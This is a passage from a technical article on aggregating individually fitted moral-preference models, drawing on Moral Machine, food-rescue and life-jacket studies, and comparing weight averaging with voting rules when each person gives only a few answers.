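The three-person example shows that averaging can go wrong. To measure how often it does, Noothigattu and colleagues ran 3,000 test cases on the Moral Machine data. To estimate the full soft vote, they repeatedly picked a random person and drew a ranking from that person's model. They then applied Borda count to these rankings and compared the winner with the option that scored highest under the average weights.

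The two agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1 percent with ten. The average therefore picked a different outcome in about 54 of the 3,000 two-option cases and about 147 of the 3,000 ten-option cases. Some of these differences may come from sampling, since a random sample of rankings can produce the wrong winner in a close vote. The team does not report whether the others were near-ties or dilemmas on which people were deeply divided.

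This is good evidence that averaging approximates a vote among the fitted models, but not that it approximates a vote among the people, because both sides of the comparison use the same fitted weights. The team acknowledges that nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together. If 14 answers are too few to fit someone's weights well, the same errors affect both the average and the vote.

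The team also ran simulations with known weights, where agreement on five options rose to 93.9 percent as the number of voters grew. These simulations favored averaging because they drew voters' weights from a normal distribution, as Kim's team also assumes. With two options and a large population of such voters, the average weights and the soft vote always agree, because opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean.

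Noothigattu's team called the loss from averaging surprisingly small. Kahng and colleagues were more cautious and wrote of a "possibly significant loss to accuracy".

Summarising the population by a mixture of several models, each representing part of the population, might be more accurate than using a single model. Noothigattu and colleagues left this as an open question. Someone would need a good way to find the mixture, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that voting rules agree on it. The 55–45 population above is in effect a mixture of two models, and there Borda and Copeland pick different winners. Using a mixture would therefore mean having to choose a voting rule again, which the single summary had made unnecessary.

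### A system in which the models do vote

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, receives surplus food from shops and other donors and chooses which organisation gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system that uses separate models of the people involved to recommend recipients.

The researchers built 23 models: three for employees, six for donors, eight for recipient organisations and six for volunteers. Each participant chose between two possible recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. Thirteen participants later made another 50 to 100 choices. The researchers fitted a probit model to each person's choices, as Noothigattu's team had done.

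Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rule with the fitted model, ten chose the model and five chose their rule. One manager kept his rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers on new comparisons and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Voting can therefore use these rules in place of fitted models, whereas averaging weights requires everyone's views in the same form.

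For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count, weighting each vote by the person's role. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on role, and on average they gave 46 percent of it to employees, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Because there were only three employees, each one's model has about eight times the influence of a donor's. The system shows the top twelve recipients to a human dispatcher, who makes the final decision.

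Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. The algorithm spread donations more evenly, with a Gini index of 42 compared with 68 for the dispatchers (zero would mean every organisation received the same number). It also sent food to areas with higher poverty, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

The combined models improved on the dispatchers' habits, at least on past data. The researchers did not test weight averaging on the same donations, so it is unclear whether voting was responsible. Keeping separate models has a clearer practical benefit, because the dispatcher's screen shows how each group ranked a recipient on average, and the dispatcher can see any disagreement between groups when making the decision.

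Participants mostly liked the method, and several called it democratic. One volunteer worried that she could not tell whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors

Combining the separate models' votes requires a voting rule. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same food project, base the choice on the fact that the ballots are predictions. A good rule for virtual democracy should usually give the same result on the predicted ballots as it would on people's true rankings.

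To study this, they assume that each person has a true ranking and that the model's prediction varies randomly around it. They use the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is multiplied by a constant, φ, for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. The predictions are almost perfect when φ is close to zero and random when it is one.

Their main theorem concerns Borda count. If one option's average score is far enough above another's on the true rankings, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap has to be larger when the predictions are less accurate.

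A second theorem shows that Copeland's rule, along with any other rule that follows the majority's ranking whenever majorities are free of cycles, has no such protection. In the 55–45 population, for example, the true majority prefers A to B. Suppose φ is one half, so that the models put neighbouring options in the wrong order a third of the time and options two places apart about 24 percent of the time. The larger group ranks A directly above B, so a third of its predicted ballots reverse them. The smaller group ranks A two places below B, so only about 24 percent of its predicted ballots reverse them. As a result, 52.6 percent of all predicted ballots rank B above A. Adding voters makes this wrong result more certain. Under Borda count, B wins on both the true and the predicted rankings.

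Borda count tolerates errors in the sense that it picks the same winner despite them, but that winner may be the wrong choice. Someone who thinks that A should win because 55 percent of people put it first would still object to a rule that reliably picks B. With two options, both rules follow the majority, so the finding on error tolerance matters for a food bank with hundreds of possible recipients but not for a standard Moral Machine dilemma.

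Kahng and colleagues tested Borda count in simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When the noise parameter φ was 0.3 or less, prediction errors never reversed the order of two options. With noisier predictions, options with similar scores sometimes switched places, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap between their scores grew.

According to the paper, the food-bank models predict pairwise comparisons with about 90 percent accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested the fitted models of 14 participants on new comparisons and found an average accuracy of 83 percent, with a range of 56 to 94 percent. The theory does not describe this spread because it uses the same error rate for everyone.

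The assumption that voters' errors are independent matters more. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but if every model lacks a feature that people care about, all the ballots can be wrong in the same direction. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* raises a similar concern about kidney allocation, arguing that combined preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models do not accurately describe how people decide.

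Hierarchical estimation also creates shared errors, because it pulls the estimates for everyone with few answers towards the same group mean. It may still make each ballot more accurate, but the guarantee for Borda count does not automatically hold for a vote among hierarchical models, so anyone combining the two methods would have to check it again.

### The design in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still uses this design, though mostly only parts of it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* keeps the separate fits, fitting 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers, but has the countries vote on whole policies, each of which is also a set of weights. A country approves a policy if the two agree on more than half of the simulated dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion.

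The recent proposal closest to virtual democracy is Freedman's (2026) *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, which uses a "jury" of models, each representing one person, to choose among a language model's possible responses. Each juror ranks the responses, and a voting rule determines the winner. The jurors share a small set of scoring functions, learned from everyone's answers together, but each gives those functions its own weights. A new person can therefore be added to the jury after answering relatively few questions.

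Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes. Adding a near-copy of an option does not change the outcome under this rule, which matters because language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses. She also tested Copeland, Borda and plurality on simulated people from three centuries and found that the choice of rule could substantially affect the result.

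*Lark* (2025), a system of language-model agents, also uses Borda count. Stakeholders rank possible strategies, and the system combines the rankings, giving more weight to more influential stakeholders. Voters can easily manipulate Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, though the paper describes its method as robust to strategic manipulation.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a problem further from moral dilemmas. They collected 61 language models from academic researchers and combined up to 32 of them by methods including debate, majority voting and merging the models' internal parameters. Contributors supply whole models instead of answers, and the main tests measure abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge.

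Researchers have also studied averaging people's weights. Baharav and colleagues call Borda count the canonical choice for virtual democracy, but they study fixed sets of weights because these make explicit which priorities apply in every case. They compared averaging with Borda count on data from the Moral Machine, kidney allocation and 412 Food Rescue. People's agreement with the results was almost the same under both methods until the researchers altered the data to make the voters more divided.

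## When each person answers only a few dilemmas

Averaging weights and voting both start from a fitted model of each person, but a typical Moral Machine visitor answers too few dilemmas to fit one without further assumptions. Errors from fitting models to so few answers can distort a vote even when they would cancel out in an average.

### Why 14 answers cannot fix 23 weights

Suppose Flora has judged two dilemmas, and the model has three features: children, doctors and people who crossed on red. In the first, she saved a child instead of a doctor. In the second, she saved a doctor who had crossed on red instead of an adult with none of the three features. Subtracting the rejected outcome's features from the chosen outcome's gives (1, −1, 0) for the first dilemma and (0, 1, 1) for the second.

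Weights of 2 for a child, 1 for a doctor and 0 for a red-light crosser explain both of her choices. The scores differ by 1 in each dilemma, so the probit model gives her two answers a joint probability of 0.84 × 0.84, or 71 percent. Doubling the weights raises this to 95.5 percent, and tripling them to 99.7 percent. Scaling the weights up always improves the fit, so there is no best-fitting set.

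Her answers also leave some of her opinions unknown. Weights of 0, −1 and 2 produce the same two score differences, but they describe someone who counts doctors as worth less than other adults and prefers to save people who cross on red. If Flora later has to choose between a doctor and another adult, both crossing on green, the two sets of weights predict opposite choices.

The same thing happens with 14 answers and 23 weights if the 14 feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Some set of weights then gives every chosen outcome a lead of 1, whatever the person chose, so even someone who flipped coins would seem to have principles that explain every answer. As with Flora, scaling up these weights always improves the fit, so a separate fit without a penalty has no finite solution.

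In a real session, some of the differences may not be independent, and contradictory answers to similar dilemmas can stop some weights from growing. Other weights remain undetermined. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that a data set with fewer observations than features cannot span the whole feature space.

Even unlimited answers from a visitor could not determine one combination of the 23 weights. The feature "number of characters" is the sum of the 20 character counts, so adding 1 to its weight and subtracting 1 from each character's weight changes no score difference. This does not affect predictions, but it means nobody can interpret the weight on "number of characters" by itself. The other 22 independent combinations do affect predictions, but 14 answers can provide information about at most 14 of them, leaving at least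 eight undetermined.

A finite fit needs more than one answer per weight. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), a finite fit exists only if no set of weights can perfectly separate the two kinds of answers. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) shows that large data sets have a sharp threshold for whether a finite fit exists, which depends on the number of features per observation and how strongly the features predict the answers. With 22 features and dilemmas that have no special structure, someone who answered by coin flip would need 44 answers to have an even chance of a finite fit. Someone with firm values would need more, because consistent answers are easier to separate perfectly.

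Noothigattu and colleagues describe no penalty, so the lack of a finite solution also affects the soft vote, which they treat as their ideal. As the weights grow, the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The soft vote then becomes a hard vote, and hesitant people look certain.

A penalty on large weights makes the solution finite but doesn't supply the missing information. For Flora, the smallest weights that explain both answers equally well are in the ratio 1 to 0 to 1, which makes her indifferent to doctors and as keen to save red-light crossers as children. A hierarchical model fills in the missing information from other people's answers. If most people in the group value doctors and disapprove of crossing on red, the model attributes her second answer to support for doctors.

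*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* avoids the problem by fitting models to whole countries. It drops any country whose fitted model matches less than half of that country's own answers. A typical visitor's separate model would easily pass this check, since it can match all 14 answers, but passing wouldn't show at all how well the model predicts a fifteenth.

### Simulated voters and real ones

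Noothigattu's team tested its separate fits on simulated voters whose true weights it knew. In the main version, 20 voters with ten weights each compared pairs of random outcomes. The team fitted each voter's weights, took a soft vote by Borda count among five new options, and checked whether the winner was the same as with the true weights. It then changed one setting at a time:

| Simulated setting | Correct winner with 30 comparisons per voter | Correct winner with 100 comparisons per voter |
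|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |

The fits are useful even in the hardest setting, since guessing would pick the winner among five options 20 percent of the time. But 30 comparisons for 20 features is 1.5 comparisons per weight, and the Moral Machine provides about 0.6 per weight.

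The percentages describe the group's decision, not the accuracy of anyone's weights. Going from 20 to 40 voters improved the result because random errors partly cancel, even though each voter's own fit was no better. The team similarly expects much of the noise from visitors who answer carelessly to cancel when it combines the models. With 1.3 million people, this is plausible for random errors, but not for errors that the models share.

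The simulated voters were also easier to learn from than people are, because they followed the weighted-sum formula exactly. Given the spread of weights and outcomes in the ten-feature version, they would choose the higher-scoring option about 94 percent of the time.

In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers, using data from real people. They asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on an aircraft that is about to crash. Each person ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios, most with two passengers and the rest with three or four. The rankings give 30 pairwise comparisons per person. The passengers differed in seven features, including age, health, number of dependents and chance of survival.

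The researchers fitted several kinds of model to each person's choices. The simplest was a lexicographic rule, which uses only the most important feature on which the passengers differ, as in "save the youngest".

| Model fitted to each person | Match with the answers used for fitting | Match with other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% |
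| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The more flexible models fit the answers they were trained on much better, but were hardly any better at predicting new ones. With about 30 answers per person, the extra flexibility mostly led them to fit noise.

Asking people about their priorities did not work much better. Participants rated each feature's importance from 0 to 10, and the researchers turned the ratings into lexicographic rules, trying every combination of directions (such as favouring the young or the old). These rules matched 65 percent of people's choices, compared with 80 percent for the best rule found by exhaustive search. Many people said the chances of survival were important but seemed to overlook them when choosing.

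To test group decisions, the researchers gave each of 28 three-passenger scenarios to about 25 people, and one four-passenger scenario to everyone. They fitted models to each person's other 21 comparisons and combined the models' predictions by voting. The combined prediction matched the real winner in 34 to 62 percent of the 29 scenarios, depending on the type of model and the voting rule. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. One more correct prediction adds over three percentage points, so the study can't show which model or rule is best.

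Every type of model picked the right winner in the scenario that all 673 people had ranked. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that the larger number of voters reduced the noise. This is only one scenario, though, and it may have been easy, since one of the four passengers was a healthy five-year-old girl.

These results are much worse than the simulated ones, even though the real task had fewer features and mostly fewer options. Too few answers can't fully explain the gap, because the life-jacket models had three comparisons per feature, the same as the main simulation. Real people are also less consistent than the simulated voters, and they may not follow any of the formulas. Pooling can help with inconsistent answers, but it can't correct a formula that is wrong for everyone.

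### What the group adds

Kim and colleagues used real answers to test whether a group distribution improves predictions. They sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from their pool of 10,000 visitors. They fitted each model to eight answers per person and used it to predict the other five.

The hierarchical model was compared with three alternatives. Two used one set of weights for everyone, the first based on the 24 original counts of characters and circumstances and the second on the 18 abstract features. The third fitted each person's weights separately. The difference in accuracy between the two shared-weight models shows how much the abstract features help. Comparing the hierarchical model with the shared-weight model on abstract features shows the benefit of individual weights, and comparing it with the separate fits shows the benefit of the group distribution.

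The separate fits did not improve as the groups grew, since other people's answers cannot affect them. Both common fits improved, and the hierarchical model improved consistently. The team presents the accuracies only as a plot, so the direction of this result is clearer than its size. The smallest groups also provide little evidence. Four people have only 20 test answers between them, so chance could easily make the accuracy in one such sample ten percentage points too high or too low.

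The separate fits in this test had a fixed normal prior, which acts like a penalty and keeps the weights finite. This made them a stronger baseline than the plain fits of the 2017 voting system. The hierarchical model learned the group's average, its spread and the correlations between weights all at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Comparing it with a hierarchical model that ignores correlations would help to separate their effects.

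Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared the hierarchical model with separate fits that had no prior. They simulated Moral Machine visitors who each judged 13 dilemmas, using a group mean and covariance similar to those Kim's team had estimated for Denmark. The hierarchical model predicted choices better than the separate fits in every test, including those in which the weights followed skewed distributions, contrary to the model's assumption that they are normally distributed. The result was the same in an abstract dilemma with 16 features and no car.

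The researchers gave the hierarchical model the exact group mean and covariance, which no real study could do. With real data, the model has to estimate both from the same few answers per person. The study therefore shows how much an accurate group distribution can help, but not how much an estimated one would.

Wiedeman and colleagues also trained a neural network on up to 2,000 simulated people. It made the same prediction for everyone who faced a given dilemma, yet it predicted choices better than the hierarchical model when the weights were skewed. Giving it eight answers from the person being predicted made no significant difference. With so few answers per person, a model that fits the population well can predict choices better than one that models each person poorly.

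### Sharing features instead of opinions

A model can also use the same features for everyone but give each person their own weights, as the scoring functions of Freedman's jurors do. For *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people each judge 20 everyday moral dilemmas. A language model encoded each option as 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a person's weights from 20 choices. The team therefore had another language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten dimensions, such as social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition.

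The team then used a penalized fit to estimate ten weights separately for each person from their choices. Among the 153 participants who only made choices, these fits predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than fits on ten random dimensions. Kim's abstract features serve the same purpose, but Kim's team chose them by hand.

Other participants saw how the model interpreted each of their choices and could correct it. The team used these corrections as a prior, so the fit pulled each person's estimated values towards those they had endorsed rather than towards a group average. Letting people accept or remove interpretations added 4.5 points of accuracy, and letting them adjust the interpretations on a five-level scale added 2.3. The prior helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. This could suit someone with unusual convictions, because the fit would not pull their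 estimated values towards the majority when they had answered only a few dilemmas.

The strength of the pull still matters. The team used 2.0 in the experiment, but later tests on held-out choices mostly favoured values between 0.01 and 1.0. A hierarchical model would instead estimate the strength from the answers.

People's approval of their own profile is not good evidence that it is accurate. In a parallel experiment about films, letting people accept or remove interpretations did not improve predictions, but participants still preferred the summaries that used their corrections.

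### What few answers do to a vote

A model can predict individual choices well and still give an inaccurate vote count. A single set of weights fitted to everyone might predict most people's choices correctly, but if everyone voted according to it, every vote would be unanimous. Separate and hierarchical fits can also distort the count, in opposite directions.

In Dora's invented group, the weights on sparing the young follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. About 69 percent of the group has a weight above zero and so favours sparing the young in a dilemma where only age differs. Suppose everyone has answered only a few dilemmas, so each person's separate estimate has a sampling variance of 4.

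The separate estimates then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and only 59 percent of them are above zero. Errors make more supporters look like opponents than the reverse, because there are more supporters to begin with, so the majority looks smaller than it is.

Shrinkage moves each estimate 80 percent of the way towards 0.5, which reduces the variance of the estimates to 0.2 and puts 87 percent of them above zero. Dora's estimate from her own answers alone was −2, and it shrinks to exactly 0. Only people whose answers favour the old more strongly than hers still count as opponents, so the majority looks much larger than it is.

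A soft vote based on the full posterior corrects this by splitting each person's vote according to the probability that their weight is above zero, given their answers and the group distribution. Dora gives half a vote to each side. Averaging the probabilities over everyone gives 69 percent, the share of the group distribution above zero. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about each person's values, unlike the earlier soft votes, which reflected how consistently people follow their values.

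| Sampling variance of each person's estimate | Hard vote, separate fits | Hard vote, shrunken estimates | Soft vote, full posterior | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 71% | 69% | 69% |

As each person answers more dilemmas, both hard votes approach the true share. The soft vote needs the group distribution as well as split votes. If it used only each person's separate estimate and sampling variance, it would show 57 percent support when the sampling variance is 4, which is further from the truth than the hard vote from separate fits.

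Shrinkage improves individual ballots but can make the vote total less accurate. When the sampling variance is 4, the separate fits put 66 percent of people on the correct side, and the shrunken estimates put 72 percent there. But the total from the shrunken estimates is off by 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for the separate fits, because most of the shrunken estimates' errors count opponents as supporters.

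Weight averaging has no such problem in this example, because the estimates have a mean of 0.5 before and after shrinkage. This assumes that the separate fits are finite and that their errors average to zero. Unpenalised fits to 14 Moral Machine answers don't satisfy this assumption.

All these methods pick the same winner in Dora's group, since every count is above one half. The distortion matters when the decision depends on the size of the majority. Suppose the car may swerve only if two thirds of a group support swerving, and the group's score differences in favour of swerving have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1. True support is 62 percent, so the car should stay on course. But with a sampling variance of 4, the shrunken estimates would show 75 percent support, and the car would swerve.

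Thomas Louis described this problem in 1984, showing that estimates which are individually as accurate as possible vary too little as a set. He proposed spreading them out until their variance matches the variance of the group. In Dora's group, this restores the hard vote to 69 percent. It also raises the average squared error of the individual estimates from 0.8 to 1.1, which is still far below the separate fits' error of 4. In 1998, Wei Shen and Louis extended this work with compromise estimates designed to perform well at estimating individual values, ranking people and describing the whole distribution, since no single set of estimates is best at all three.

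Keeping the full posterior avoids having to choose one set of estimates, but the accuracy of the soft vote depends on the group distribution. The 69 percent is correct because the example assumes the right mean, variance and shape. A normal distribution could give the wrong share for a group with two opposed camps.

No published study appears to have applied the same voting rule to both separate and hierarchical fits of the same people. Wiedeman and colleagues compared the two kinds of fit without using a voting rule, and Mohsin and colleagues applied voting rules only to separate fits. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining people's weights, but they fitted each person separately. Their Moral Machine analysis included only visitors who gave 100 to 500 answers, which largely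 avoids the shortage of data but leaves out almost everyone who used the site.

Researchers could use those frequent visitors' answers to make the missing comparison. They could hide all but 14 of each visitor's answers, fit both kinds of model to those 14, and check which model's vote comes closer to the result based on all the answers. People who played at least eight sessions may have unusual opinions, but the test would use real choices, and the full set of answers would give a reasonable estimate of the right result.

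## When people disagree: one spread of opinion or several camps

In Dora's invented group, the weights followed a normal distribution, and estimation errors changed the size of the majority but not the winner. If a group consists of opposed camps instead, a model that assumes a normal distribution can put the majority on the wrong side.

### When the majority follows the average

Kim and colleagues assume that people's weights follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. Take two options, a and b, and let x be the list of differences between their features. A person with weights w has the score difference w·x. Across the group, these score differences also follow a normal distribution, with mean m·x and variance xᵀΣx. This gives

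share preferring a to b = Φ(m·x / √(xᵀΣx))

The share is above one half exactly when m·x is above zero, meaning that the group mean scores option a higher. With two options, a hard vote and the group mean therefore always choose the same option, however much people differ. Disagreement affects only the size of the majority. If the mean score difference is 0.5, the majority is 69 percent when the standard deviation across people is 1, and 54 percent when it is 5. A soft vote moves the share closer to one half but never past it.

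The argument holds for any distribution in which the people on one side of the centre mirror those on the other, not just the normal distribution. This symmetry also rules out majority cycles, so Copeland's rule picks the option that scores highest under the group mean.

Borda count may still pick a different option. Suppose a car can take course A, B or C. A kills one group of people. B and C both kill a different group, and C also kills a dog. Almost everyone slightly prefers B to C, and opinions about A vary widely.

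| Comparison | Mean score difference | Standard deviation across people | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| A over C | 0.3 | 1 | 62% |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98% |

A has the highest average score and beats both B and C head to head. But B wins the Borda count, with an average score of 0.46 + 0.98 = 1.44 to A's 0.54 + 0.62 = 1.16. B wins only because the options include C, which hardly anyone wants and which B beats by a wider margin than A does.

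Plurality picks A here, but it can also go wrong when two options are nearly identical, because they split the vote. Suppose A and B are the similar pair, 58 percent of people prefer A to B, and 54 percent prefer A to C. With the same standard deviations as before, C gets about 45 percent of first places, A 31 percent and B 24 percent, so C wins even though A has the highest average score.

This is consistent with the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues that all reasonable voting rules accept the option with the highest average score. The theorem applies to a summary model in which each option's score varies independently and by the same amount. Among people with different weights, the scores of similar options rise and fall together, so the spread in the difference between two options' scores varies from pair to pair.

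### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a yes-or-no decision depends on one weight, and people favour yes if their weight is above zero. Sixty percent of the group have a weight of −0.5 and 40 percent have a weight of +2. A majority favours no, but the average weight is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5, so deciding by the average gives yes.

No amount of data would remove this conflict, because weight averaging counts how strongly people feel and a hard vote does not. Someone has to choose between them, and an analyst who chooses the vote still has to count it correctly, which is difficult with short questionnaires.

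Suppose everyone has answered so few questions that each person's separate estimate has a sampling variance of 6. The analyst fits one normal group distribution with the correct mean, 0.5, and the correct variance, 1.5. Shrinkage then moves every estimate 80 percent of the way towards 0.5, so a person counts as a no only if their separate estimate is below −2.

| How the analyst counts votes | Yes votes, sampling variance 6 | Yes votes, sampling variance 0.06 |
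|---|---|---|
| Hard vote, separate fits | 57% | 41% |
| Hard vote, shrunken estimates | 82% | 41% |
| Soft vote, full posterior | 66% | 45% |
| True share | 40% | 40% |

With few answers, all three methods give a majority for yes. The separate fits make no assumption about how weights are distributed across the group, so their error comes from scarce data alone. Noise flips the estimated votes of 42 percent of opponents to yes but only 21 percent of supporters to no, because the opponents' weights are close to zero and the supporters' are further from it.

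The assumed shape also causes part of the error in the two hierarchical counts. The soft vote recovered the true share exactly in Dora's group, but here it gives 66 percent, which is the share of a normal curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1.5 that lies above zero. The curve has the right centre and width, but it places many people at values that nobody in the group has.

Longer questionnaires would help, but surveying more people would not, because even a million short questionnaires would only produce the same wrong counts more precisely. Reducing the sampling variance to 0.06 takes roughly a hundred times as many answers per person, and by then each person's own answers outweigh the assumed curve.

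### Repairing the shape

One repair is a mixture model, which replaces the single normal distribution with several. Each camp k has its own mean m_k, its own covariance Σ_k and a share π_k of the population:

w_i ~ π_1 Normal(m_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K Normal(m_K, Σ_K)

Bayes' rule then gives each person a probability of belonging to each camp. If the model's estimates of the two camps in the example were exact, the soft vote would be 40 percent for yes even with a sampling variance of 6.

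A hard vote could still go wrong. If each person's vote goes to the camp they more probably belong to, 33 percent vote yes, which gets the winner right but exaggerates the majority. If each vote instead follows the person's average estimated weight, 78 percent vote yes and the wrong side wins, because anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of belonging to the strong camp has an average above zero and counts as a supporter. The correct shape therefore doesn't help much if the analyst reduces each person to one average weight before voting.

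The model has to learn the camps from the answers. With 18 features, each additional camp adds 18 means, up to 171 distinct covariance entries and a population share to estimate. The Danish sample, with 1,287 answers, could hardly support many camps, but a large crowd could in principle. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proved that, under ideal conditions, two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, so a survey might reveal that camps exist without showing who belongs to which.

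The analyst also has to choose the number of camps. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) sorted survey respondents by how much they valued principles such as privacy in AI systems. It used a latent class model, a mixture in which everyone in a class has the same preferences. Four classes did better than three or five on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it does not prove that four camps exist, because such a model needs several classes to approximate even a single smooth spread of opinion.

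Another check is whether the model can assign each person to a camp with high probability. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) fitted two types of people to choices in an economic experiment, and notes that a good mixture should put most membership probabilities close to 0 or 1. A mixture fitted to short questionnaires would fail this check even if the camps were real. In the two-camp example, with a sampling variance of 6, even a model given the exact distribution of each camp would place only 8 percent of people in a camp with more than 90 percent probability.

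In that experiment, both types also cared to some degree about acting as they would want everyone to act, so they did not oppose each other. When the researchers presented the task as a market, they estimated this concern at 0.15 for one type and 0.33 for the other. A mixture model can separate people who care a little from people who care a lot, and in that case the majority and the average would usually agree.

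Analysts can also give known subgroups their own means. If all the opponents lived in one country and all the supporters in another, the model would estimate means of −0.5 and 2 with almost no variation inside each country, and it would need few answers per person. If both countries had the same 60–40 division, splitting the data by country would change nothing. This approach is easier to fit than a mixture, but it works only if the analyst has recorded the characteristic that divides people.

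Heavier tails solve a narrower problem, that of a few people with extreme weights. A Student's t distribution resembles a normal distribution but gives extreme weights more probability, so the model pulls a person with unusual convictions less strongly towards the group. It also limits how far a few extreme people can move the centre. Suppose 95 percent of people have weights close to −0.1 and 5 percent have weights close to 10. The average is about 0.4, but the centre of a fitted t distribution with heavy tails would stay near −0.1, on the majority's side of zero. A camp of 40 percent is too large to treat as outliers, and no symmetric curve with one peak can describe a group divided that way.

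### How people disagree about moral dilemmas

Countries seem to differ more in how strongly their people hold moral preferences than in which preferences they hold. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that the Moral Machine experiment found nine preferences that people around the world shared. The strongest were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, whose participants weighted these preferences differently. Western participants, for example, were much more likely to show a strong preference for saving the greater number.

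Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a similar pattern in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern was qualitatively the same in all 42 countries, but its strength varied substantially.

Country averages can hide camps, though. If every country had the 60–40 population from the example, every average would be 0.5, and the world would appear to agree on yes.

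Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate weights to each person in four data sets. People's weights pointed in different directions in the Moral Machine data and in judgments about chatbot responses, but differed mostly in size in kidney allocation and food donation. The size of fitted weights also reflects how consistently someone answers, so some of that difference may have little to do with how much people care.

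They also considered a population like the one in the example, in which a small group feels strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way. In theory, following the majority there can lose almost all the benefit of the best compromise. They report that none of the four data sets had this structure. That is the best evidence that a mild majority facing a strong minority is uncommon, but the analysis adds up gains and losses over many dilemmas, so individual dilemmas could still divide people this way.

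Noothigattu and colleagues found that weight averaging and voting agreed 98.2 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they compared averaging with a soft vote. In the two-camp population, the 60 percent who favour no are nearly indifferent, so under the probit model they would answer yes 31 percent of the time. The 40 percent who favour yes would answer no only 2 percent of the time. The soft vote would therefore give yes 58 percent, even if everyone's weights were known exactly. Averaging would also choose yes, so the two methods would agree even though most people favour no.

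The answers to a single dilemma cannot show whether camps exist, because a divided crowd and an almost indifferent one can produce the same percentages. Answers to several related comparisons are more informative. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time. If each person had the same score for each snack as everyone else, the last figure would be above 84 percent. Different tastes can explain the pattern if, for example, 58 percent of people rank both chocolates above fruit snacks and 39 percent put fruit snacks first.

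A normal distribution can produce the same three percentages without any camps if people disagree a lot about chocolate against fruit and very little about the two chocolates. To tell a wide spread from separate camps, researchers need enough answers from the same people to see whether the distribution has a gap in the middle.

### When the weighted sum itself is wrong

Some apparent disagreement may come from the scoring formula. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 15.2 million Moral Machine answers to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. A model with one set of weights, covering the 20 character types, whether the car had to swerve and whether pedestrians were crossing illegally, predicted 75.6 percent of held-out answers. A neural network that could combine the features in any way predicted 76.8 percent.

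Always predicting the most common answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4 percent of the time. About a fifth of the answers therefore went against the majority in their own dilemma, and no model that makes the same prediction for everyone could have got them right. (The researchers calculated this ceiling on the same data it predicts, so the true ceiling is probably a little lower.)

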